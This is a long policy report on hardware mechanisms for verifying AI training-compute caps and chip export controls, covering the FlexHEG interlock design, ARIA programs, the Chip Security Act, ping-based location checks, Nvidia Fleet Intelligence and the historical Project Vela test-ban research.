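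Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would reduce repairs. This works best in designs like Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where every chip connects through central switches. In Google's grid layout, a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors. Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit one particular chip, but a single break-in exposes every accelerator inside.

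### Putting the checker on the network card

The guarantee processor must be simple enough for both sides to examine, yet fast enough to redo a sample of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne want it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the total. To guard against hardware Trojans, they propose publishing the design and scanning randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

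The processor would be most secure inside the accelerator's own silicon. However, Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older ones in leading AI development. They prefer to put the processor in the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers, which shows that a company other than the accelerator's maker can replace this part.

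A guarantee processor on the card acts as an "interlock" that all data must pass through when moving between the server and the wider network. The processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. Before a job starts, the owner declares which accelerators will exchange data, and each interlock sends its encryption key only to the declared recipients, so an undeclared accelerator that intercepts the traffic can't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data at the interlock takes the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing capacity, compared with 11% for encrypting everything that moves between the chip and its memory.

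Some traffic bypasses the card, though, because Nvidia's racks link their 72 accelerators through separate, faster connections. This matters little under a cap of 10^26 operations. If each accelerator sustained 10^15 operations per second, one rack would need 44 years to reach the cap, so a forbidden run would have to use more racks and send data between them through the network cards. Under a cap of 10^24, a single rack could reach the limit in about five months without sending any data through the cards.

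### Counting one training run across many accelerators

Each accelerator has information about only its own share of the arithmetic, so an owner could describe one large training run as many small ones. Petrie and Aarne's method tags every piece of data with a record of how much computation contributed to it.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and returns the data with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every accelerator that has contributed:

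1. **Reset.** The accelerator switches off long enough to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. **Count.** The interlock raises its own count as the accelerator works.
3. **Send.** When data leaves, the interlock puts its whole log in front of it.
4. **Merge.** The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its log. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

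If *L*ᵢ(*s*) is the count that interlock *i* holds for accelerator *s*, then on receiving data from interlock *j* it sets

*L*ᵢ(*s*) = max(*L*ᵢ(*s*), *L*ⱼ(*s*))

and the total is the sum of *L*ᵢ(*s*) over all *s*. In the example, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A's own count stays at 2,000, it adds B's 1,000, and the total is the correct 3,000.

A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Sending it over an 800-gigabit link would take 0.3 milliseconds, which would add little to the time needed to send a gigabyte of data but would considerably delay a short message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarize the counts for groups of accelerators.

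An owner could try to hide past operations by training a model partway, exporting it, and bringing it back disguised as training data with a count of zero. To prevent this, the interlock hashes incoming data. An auditor could vouch that the hashed data came from people, or the rules could require proof that the data existed months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, an owner would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

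The method depends on a trustworthy count at each accelerator but does not ensure one. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from the accelerator's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use. Ansari objects to relying on performance counters because firmware can access them, and that objection also applies here.

In their more ambitious proposal, the owner's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample. If it rechecks one operation in 192, the chance that 1,000 false results all go undetected is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. But this catches only false results in declared work. If the owner ran extra operations without declaring them, the processor would have nothing to recheck, so it would need other evidence that the accelerator was idle, such as power readings.

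### Who may change the rules

The parties might want to lower the cap or close a loophole after installing the hardware. The guarantee processor accepts an update if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. With five states and *k* = 4, any four can impose a new rule and any two can block one. A group of allies could outvote a rival and restrict its accelerators, so each side would probably insist on a veto.

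An owner might not install an update. This is acceptable for verification because each signed statement identifies the rules it refers to. To enforce new rules, the parties could require every accelerator to obtain a new license regularly, perhaps every three months. Each license would specify the oldest permitted version, and the processor would stop an accelerator without a valid license. Whoever issues the licenses could then shut down another country's data centers by not issuing new ones.

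A basic level of service that nobody can revoke would reduce this threat. However, if someone found a flaw in the rules for that basic service, the other parties couldn't force an owner to install a fix.

### Getting two blocs to trust one device

Aarne and Petrie consider adapting existing security designs, developing a new one jointly, or having each bloc supply its own version of the same part. In a duplicated design, all data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection, so the blocs might place one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the design could still be viable if overhead rose from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost, which would add $1,500 for a $30,000 accelerator.

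They expect the enclosure to be harder to agree on than the processor. Engineers can check parts of a circuit design or program with mathematical proofs, but they have no comparable way to show that an enclosure will keep out every tool. Joint design would at least force each side to justify its choices, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to hide.

### The four development projects

Petrie and Aarne divide the engineering into four projects, which teams could partly carry out in parallel.

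| Project | Main result | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested way to add seals, locks and cameras to existing data centers | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards and an open design for a new processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of computation | A language for describing AI workloads and ways to check the descriptions | About 24 person-years |
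| Automatic rule checks | Software that decides whether recorded work follows the rules | 4 person-years for basic checks, at least 10 for advanced ones |

Without the advanced checks, these estimates add up to 42–82 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the labor would cost about $13–25 million. The upper part of the paper's $10–100 million range would therefore leave a lot of money for manufacturing prototypes and paying experts to attack them.

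The schedule looks less realistic. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers companies were planning. But they also estimated that deployment would take two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate, so even a fully funded project that began when the reports appeared would have finished between 2027 and 2029.

### Weaknesses the authors admit

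When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products, all from IBM or Private Machines, held the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per device. The estimate of $80 million to alter 8,000 accelerators, which assumes $10,000 each, could therefore be far too low or far too high.

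A state that helps design the enclosure could also plant a weakness in it, for example by choosing a material that a certain type of laser can defeat. Petrie and Aarne answer that FlexHEG only needs to make the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that made violations less attractive. The convention is a poor precedent, since it has no regular inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it.

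An owner could get around a cap without tampering by training several models, each below the cap and specialized in one kind of question, and combining them into a system that took more than 10^26 operations in total. The guarantee processors would detect only separate, permitted runs. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and they suggest that regulators could look for groups of similar runs.

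### What ARIA funds instead

Safeguarded AI supports work on mathematical proofs that AI systems stay within set limits. Similar methods could help show that a guarantee processor's software follows its specification, but they wouldn't help with the enclosure.

**Scaling Trust** is a £49.8 million program to help AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf, deal securely with one another. One of its research areas is physical foundations for trust, including PUFs and tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA's example is a tamper-resistant sensor, not an accelerator. ARIA planned to spend £2–3 million on a research center in this area and £100,000–300,000 on each smaller project.

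The program's thesis also suggests that ARIA wouldn't rely on today's secure hardware to verify a treaty. ARIA recommends such hardware for low-stakes dealings and advanced cryptography for high-stakes ones. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly would remove the need for a trusted chip, but producing them for a large training run would currently take far more computation than the run itself.

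Before the main program, ARIA funded 14 short discovery projects, which its *Scaling Trust* project page lists as completed. None of the titles mentions AI chips, tamper evidence or chip verification. The closest is a University of Cambridge project on cryptographically verifiable supply chain data. ARIA planned to sign its first main awards by June 2026 and has since accepted proposals in quarterly batches, so later projects may be more closely related to these topics. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes another call in mid-2026 for about ten early projects on trust in the physical world, each receiving up to £500,000.

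A team could reasonably propose the tamper-evident enclosure to Scaling Trust. At 2–10 person-years, it would probably fit within the program's limit of £3 million per project, but the complete FlexHEG effort would not.

**Scaling Compute** aims to make AI computing much cheaper. Its Scaling Inference Lab is a testbed for new AI hardware, meant to help developers make that hardware faster and cheaper. Engineers could in principle also use the lab to measure how much a sealed enclosure raises an accelerator's temperature or how much an interlock slows its network traffic. Testing tamper protection, however, would require a team that tries to break it.

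The FlexHEG study could compare designs and estimate costs on paper, but it could not measure how often a mesh gives a false alarm beside a 1,200-watt chip, or how long a skilled attacker needs to get through it. Measuring these requires a hardware program that builds prototypes and pays people to try to break them.

ARIA has not started a program to build the hardware, and money alone doesn't explain why. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) planned a program of £10–100 million in the field that produced Scaling Trust. That budget is more than enough for most of the range that Petrie and Aarne propose, but ARIA chose to spend it on AI agents.

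### How FlexHEG measures up

FlexHEG goes further toward **honest reporting** than any of the American programs because it includes a method for combining counts from many accelerators into a total for one training run. The method needs a trustworthy count from each accelerator. The reports suggest several possible sources for these counts but don't show that any would withstand an owner's attacks.

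The enclosure is meant to protect against physical access by the owner, which is the right threat model. No published test shows that such an enclosure works on an AI accelerator, and the paper expresses doubt that current technology would stop a state. Tamper evidence combined with regular inspections is more realistic.

Each guarantee processor would hold its own secret key, which would meet the **identity** requirement as long as the enclosure kept the owner from extracting the key. The enclosure must also contain the accelerator, or the owner could move the network card to another server, much as it could move a SHIELD tag.

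An open processor design and parts from both blocs would make FlexHEG comparatively easy to inspect. ARIA's Scaling Trust rules would suit such a project because they normally require open-source licenses for the software it funds. However, British sponsorship might not reassure China, since Britain is a close American ally. The enclosure would also remain difficult for anyone to certify.

The cost is only a target. Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers might accept an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. For a cluster with $3 billion worth of accelerators, that would be $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million.

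## The Chip Security Act and its research provisions

ARIA paid for designs of verification hardware, but no government has ordered a chipmaker to build any. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against AI chip smuggling, comes closest. It would require a way to detect whether an exported chip has ended up in China or another prohibited country.

On December 4, 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, and its final text was not public. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. The Trump administration had not endorsed the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution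 argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president wants the military funding and will have to sign almost anything that comes with it.

### Two versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (US Congress, 2025) in May 2025. A House committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House defense bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Eastland's sources said the final negotiations had changed the bill very little, but the law may still differ from both texts.

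| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Location checks required within 180 days | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in one year |
| Permitted mechanisms | Any that verify location | Audits, company statements, timed signals, or others that Commerce accepts |
| Physical hardware changes for location checks | No limit | Commerce has no duty to require them |
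| Kill switches | Commerce must study ways to modify smuggled chips | Commerce has no duty to require them |
| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Research money | None authorized | None authorized |

The House amendment requires less than the Senate bill. Exporters would need a reliable way to check that a chip has not been illegally diverted, but they could do this without tracking technology. An auditor could visit the data center and count the servers, or an American company that controls the chips could periodically confirm that it still has them all. The amendment calls this confirmation an attestation, although it is a statement by a company rather than a signed report from a chip. Exporters could also use a "ping", a timed signal between the chip and a trusted server.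 The bill's term "chip security mechanism" is therefore broader than "hardware-enabled mechanism", because it includes in-person audits.

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that smugglers can get past audits by showing inspectors non-working replica servers and sending the real chips elsewhere. Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could stage them or generate the video with AI. She suggests using pings as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

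The House amendment provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Commerce would keep whatever other powers it has under export law. Supporters sometimes overstate the limits on Commerce, as when CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause on physical hardware changes covers only location checks, so Commerce could apparently still require a tamper sensor in a later round, even if vendors had to redesign their chips.

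### Bounding a chip's distance with a signal

A ping can limit where a chip might be because no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between the server and the chip can be no more than

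*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

Suppose an exporter has a license to send an AI chip to southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.006 s / 2 = 900 kilometers away. China's island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there.

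A reply after 20 milliseconds would be inconclusive. It would place the chip within 3,000 kilometers of the server, an area that includes part of China, but a slow network could also explain the delay. The server would have to try again, or a closer server would have to take over.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip that replied after 6 milliseconds is probably within 600 kilometers. An inspector shouldn't rely on this smaller figure, though, because a cheater could send the signal part of the way by microwave radio, which travels at almost the speed of light.

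IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and concludes that locating a chip by signal timing is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. A commentary in the Washington Examiner explains that attackers can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so interfering with it only enlarges the area where the chip might be. The relay attack that might have fooled a SHIELD reader would fail for the same reason.

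However, the method depends on the key staying inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer next to the landmark server, and the computer would reply on time even if the chip were in another country.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers. At the speed of light, a signal travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a short unexplained delay in the chip or the network makes the result less precise.

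Pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, as Avellar points out, and Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. If a chip never responds, Commerce learns that it is missing but not where it went. The department needs a list of the chips that should respond to notice even that. Both versions of the bill would allow it to keep a record of every exported chip, including its location and current user.

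The method is cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer gives a higher estimate of $2.5–12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The top of that range is about 60 cents a year for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

### Research provisions without a budget

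The House amendment requires Commerce to include directions for future research in its first report, due 210 days after the act becomes law. A fuller assessment must follow within two years, with three more at yearly intervals. Each assessment must examine ways to prevent tampering, along with their cost, their effect on the chip's performance and the risk that they add new vulnerabilities. Commerce must also estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale.

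That last estimate would be useful for verification, because Petrie and Aarne could not work out this cost for their enclosure. But Commerce might put its estimate in the classified annex that the amendment allows. It might also assume an attacker with a smuggler's budget, which is much smaller than a state's.

The amendment also directs Commerce to support research that would speed up the development of stronger mechanisms. Examples include updating threat models, developing practices for tracing chips and their materials, and finding ways to share this information without revealing trade secrets. NIST's traceability effort already addresses some of these topics.

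The Senate bill required Commerce to assess methods for workload verification, which means checking what a chip computes, and ways to change how a smuggled chip works. The House amendment omits both subjects. Commerce could still study workload verification under a general clause on preventing unauthorized use, but it would not have to. Workload verification was the subject in the original bill most relevant to an agreement that caps training computation.

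Neither version authorizes money for the research, so Commerce would have to use its existing budget or ask Congress for more. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already has trouble doing its work. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar says this would not fully close the gap.

The research might not affect products for years. If the act became law in December 2026 and Commerce took all the time allowed, the first requirement for stronger mechanisms might not come until the end of 2030. Vendors would then need more time to make any changes to the silicon.

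### Supporters and industry

Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 accelerators, four times the number needed to finish a training run at the 10^26 cap in a year. Smuggling therefore matters to a future agreement as well as to export controls, because a smuggled chip is very likely to be missing from any register. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asia.

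CAIS Action Fund also argues that the bill is flexible because data centers with no outside network connection can use audits, and companies do the checking themselves instead of giving the government access. According to the Senate bill, better tracking might also benefit exporters by justifying larger and faster shipments to allies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives expect mandatory tracking to discourage export deals, and trade groups say Chinese competitors would gain the business.

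The claim that tracking might be unworkable now looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and co-sponsored the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration of signal timing on H100s. But a demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't show how the method would perform against smugglers, so the industry has a stronger argument for large-scale tests first.

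In August 2025 Nvidia argued against hidden backdoors, which it said would only create vulnerabilities. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) adds that some policy experts feared location checks would lead to more intrusive controls on chips. That fear has some basis, since Foster's original plan, described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, was also to stop unlicensed chips from starting. According to Infobae, he intends to propose next year that every advanced chip verify a license before it connects. Foreign owners would then face the same risk of a shutdown as under FlexHEG's licensing scheme.

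### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia developed its own tracking software. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* described it as an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, to all customers in May 2026. On November 30, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use the software.

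By then Nvidia was under unusual political pressure. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). US authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. Nvidia announced the new rule three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee.

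TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program can read data about the chips but not change anything, and it sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia estimates a chip's location from this data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can then show the results to BIS auditors.

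Fleet Intelligence supports cryptographic attestation only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also runs on the H100's generation, but an owner could probably feed it false data more easily there. The H100 demonstration used the chip's own attestation, so the limitation seems to be in Nvidia's software, not the chip.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a number no outsider has checked. That would be about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. The company has not announced when the requirement begins, and it has not specified penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

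Even perfect location data would not reveal who is using a chip. Chinese companies can legally rent computing power abroad, so in November 2026 Commerce introduced a rule on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply data centers that provide Chinese companies with more computing than about 760 H100s, or 12 million on an official scale of chip performance. Enforcing this rule requires information about customers and how they use the chips, which a ping can't supply. Avellar's near-term methods for checking end use compare what customers declare with company records and other public information, and none measures the computation itself.

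### An American mechanism in an international agreement

Avellar suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for methods that a broader AI agreement would later need. The act would test the identity requirement better than any laboratory could, because customers around the world would hold chips with built-in keys for years, and some would have a motive to extract the keys. Commerce would learn how often chips fail to respond, how many false alarms a large system produces and how long they take to investigate. The record of exported chips could also be the starting point for an international register.

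A legal deadline would also create demand, which CHERI lacked for years. But vendors will build only what the law requires. Under the House amendment, a software ping or an auditor's visit could be enough, and neither requires an enclosure or a meter on the chip.

The act would provide only part of the verification an agreement needs. The House amendment exempts every chip inside the United States, where American companies could train a forbidden model without any check under the act. It also doesn't cover accelerators that China designs and makes for its own use.

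Export control also requires less precise location than a treaty would. Under the act, a restricted chip that turns up in China is evidence of smuggling, so finding the country is enough. A treaty would permit declared accelerators in both countries, and inspectors would need to know which building each one is in and what it is doing. If an owner moved 8,000 accelerators to a hidden site ten miles from their declared data center, their replies to pings would look the same as before at CSET's best-case accuracy. Even if the accelerators never moved, the replies would not show whether they were idle or halfway through a training run above the cap. The act therefore contributes almost nothing to honest reporting beyond location.

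China would also have little reason to accept the results. In July 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged security risks in its H20 chip and American plans for location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Chinese engineers can read the open-source part of Fleet Intelligence, but they can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service or know what the company shares with the American government.

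The timing method could work for both the United States and China because it relies on the speed of light, which neither can change. Each could run its own landmark servers in neutral countries and ping the other's declared accelerators. China would still need to know that each public key belonged to a real accelerator, because the American government could order Nvidia to vouch for a key held by an ordinary computer. Chinese inspectors would have to watch the chips being enrolled at the factory, or visit the American data centers and record the keys themselves.

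## Project Vela, ARPA's research for a test ban

DARPA once ran a large program for verifying agreements between rival states, a purpose its chip-security programs did not have. In 1959, a year after its founding, the agency, then called ARPA, took charge of Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and they disagreed about whether anyone could verify it.

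### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and designed a monitoring system of seismometers, which record ground movement, at manned control posts about 1,000 kilometers apart in earthquake regions. The hard part was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake, which the system did mainly by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every post. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first wave lifts the ground in some places and lowers it in others. A clear downward first movement at even one post therefore rules out an explosion.

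Background noise can hide the first movement of a weak event. According to a 1970s history that ARPA commissioned from Richard J. Barber Associates, American tests later in 1958 showed that the Geneva system was much weaker than the experts had believed.

If nobody could show that a seismic event was an earthquake, inspectors might have to visit the site. Robert Sproull, who directed ARPA from 1963 to 1965, recalls in DARPA's *Dr. Robert Sproull* (2006) that the proposed number of inspections went back and forth between zero and about ten. Any unidentified earthquake could use up one of these visits, so better seismometers would have made a low number easier to accept. Soviet and American scientists also disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998).

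### The Berkner panel's advice

The State Department suggested a study of the problem, and in December 1958 President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed one group to look at underground tests. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), led by Lloyd Berkner, met for two days in January to find ways of improving the Geneva system without adding manned posts. It recommended considering four:

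- **Surface waves.** Slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface differ between earthquakes and explosions. The panel estimated conservatively that they would identify 25% of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion.
- **Unmanned stations.** Automatic stations 170 kilometers apart would fill the gaps between the manned posts. Since (1,000 / 170)² is about 35, each post would need 35 of them. At $10,000–30,000 per station, the equipment would cost roughly $350,000 to $1 million per post before installation.
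- **Larger arrays.** Each post would have 100 seismometers instead of ten, because combining their readings cancels out some of the noise.
- **Deep holes.** A seismometer several thousand feet underground might detect small signals about ten times better, if engineers could keep it working there.

For the larger arrays, the panel expected that *k* times as many seismometers would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor between *k*^0.2 and *k*^0.4. Ten times as many would improve it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. If the noise at each seismometer were independent, the factor would be √10, or about 3.2, but neighboring seismometers pick up some of the same noise.

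The panel also complained that seismology had received less support than many other sciences and called for vigorous research. A second group, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, studied how to detect high-altitude tests.

When Berkner's panel considered in March how a country might cheat, it found that the most promising way to hide an underground test was to design the chamber around the bomb so that less of the shock reached distant stations (Berkner, 1959, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*). In June the American delegation gave the panel's report to the Soviet Union. The report recommended resuming underground tests as soon as feasible to find out how easily a country could cheat, according to N.Z. Press Association's *UNDERGROUND A-TESTS*.

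### Why ARPA ran the program

Leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, bitterly opposed any limit on testing, so the commission could not credibly run the research. The Air Force already had a secret detection network and much more expertise than ARPA, and it had expected to manage the work. But the government wanted a program it could discuss in public, independent of the intelligence agencies. On September 2, 1959, the Secretary of Defense assigned the research to ARPA.

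ARPA hired the Air Force's experts, who resented serving an agency that knew less than they did, to carry out much of the work. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963, admitted that "nobody in our place knew as much." His staff also had trouble getting the classified data they needed to choose research priorities and avoid repeating earlier work.

Eisenhower took a personal interest in the project. He wanted ARPA to improve detection, not just establish its limits, and he especially hoped for unmanned stations. The State Department told the program's managers that he wanted open, cooperative research whose results the Soviets could see. In May 1960 he announced a major expansion of the program to support the negotiations (Bates, *Vela Uniform*, 1961).

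According to ARPA's history, Vela's budget was about $8 million in its first year, mostly emergency money, and about $40 million in its second. By fiscal year 1963 it had reached roughly $70 million.

### Vela Uniform and the seismographs

Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Sierra with detecting high-altitude explosions from the ground, and Vela Hotel with detecting them from satellites.

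The best-known product of Vela Uniform was a worldwide network of identical seismographs. Many existing stations used different instruments, often not properly calibrated, so scientists could not easily compare their records. ARPA planned 125 standard stations in about 40 countries. The first began operating in 1961, and the number of stations peaked at about 115 in the early 1970s, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. The network also helped scientists locate many more earthquakes and map their global pattern.

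Vela Uniform also used nuclear explosions as experiments. In October 1963 it set off a 12-kiloton device called Shoal in a part of Nevada that has earthquakes, so that seismologists could compare explosion and earthquake signals from the same area. Another project, Dribble, tested the hiding method that had worried Berkner's panel. After a 1964 explosion in Mississippi salt, researchers set off a smaller one in the resulting cavity to measure how much the empty space muffled the shock.

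By 1963 the United States had largely given up on international control posts near possible test sites and intended to rely on its own and its allies' stations. These would be 2,000 to 10,000 miles from an explosion instead of less than 1,000, so ARPA moved its research towards large arrays that could pick out weak, distant signals. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million.

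### Satellites and ground stations

Vela Sierra looked for the light, radio waves and atmospheric changes that a high-altitude explosion would produce. It was the smallest part of Vela, and ARPA merged it with the satellite work by 1964.

Work on the satellites began slowly. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its weapons laboratories to work on them, and one, Sandia, set up a committee in August 1959, according to Sandia Lab News (2023). But Herbert York, then the Pentagon's head of research, expected satellites to be expensive and thought it was nonsense to suppose the Soviets would test bombs behind the moon. The Secretary of Defense approved only a limited program in November 1960.

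By mid-1961 ARPA planned to launch five pairs of satellites for $67 million, only to find out whether such satellites could detect explosions in space. ARPA got its answer from the first pair, launched in October 1963. By mid-1965 both satellites had worked three times as long as planned. ARPA spread out the remaining launches and improved the later satellites to also monitor tests in the atmosphere. The program had cost $155 million by the time ARPA handed it over in 1970.

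The contract tied the profit of the manufacturer, TRW, to the satellites' performance. TRW gained $25,000 for each satellite that passed a long test in a vacuum chamber and lost $20,000 for each that failed. It could earn another $100,000 if the first pair lasted long enough in orbit.

Experts could still disagree about what good sensors had recorded. In 1979 a Vela satellite detected a flash over the southern oceans. Sproull was convinced that it came from a South African nuclear test, but a White House panel led by Ruina, his predecessor at ARPA, concluded that it probably did not. Sproull told DARPA he thought the government had picked the panel to get that answer.

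### The treaty of 1963

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. The first satellite launch came about ten weeks after the signing, although DARPA's *Vela* puts it at three days. The Senate had already approved the treaty by then, so senators had to judge the satellites before any had flown.

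Vela still affected the debate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had to tell Congress whether the country would be safe under the treaty, and Sproull's first task at ARPA was to help them prepare. He told ARPA's historians that he doubted there would have been a treaty without the agency's work, because the military trusted its technical judgment. As a former director, he had an interest in crediting the agency, but the Joint Chiefs did need someone to vouch for the planned satellites.

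Sproull was more skeptical about the seismic research. Looking back in 2006, he thought that neither government had wanted to ban underground tests and that the dispute over inspections was therefore irrelevant. If he was right, even perfect seismographs would not have changed the 1963 treaty.

### Thirty-seven years of research

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, so seismologists had to measure the size of explosions as well as detect them. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion there produces stronger signals at distant stations than one of the same size in Nevada. American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists attributed the strong signals to the difference in rock.

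In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990, with new rules for on-site measurements.

ARPA paid for research throughout the dispute. According to the National Research Council, its seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982, and totaled $262 million for 1970–1987. ARPA's involvement ended in 1996, when countries began signing a treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones. By then it had also helped fund a prototype of the international data center for that treaty, which has still not entered into force.

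### What a chip program could copy

Vela started during negotiations, when diplomats were asking how small an underground test the United States could identify. Managers of a program on AI chips could choose an equally specific question before anyone negotiates a cap, such as whether inspectors can detect, with 95% probability, an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. They could then compare very different methods, for example a sealed enclosure and a monitor on the network cables, by how much each raises the probability of detection.

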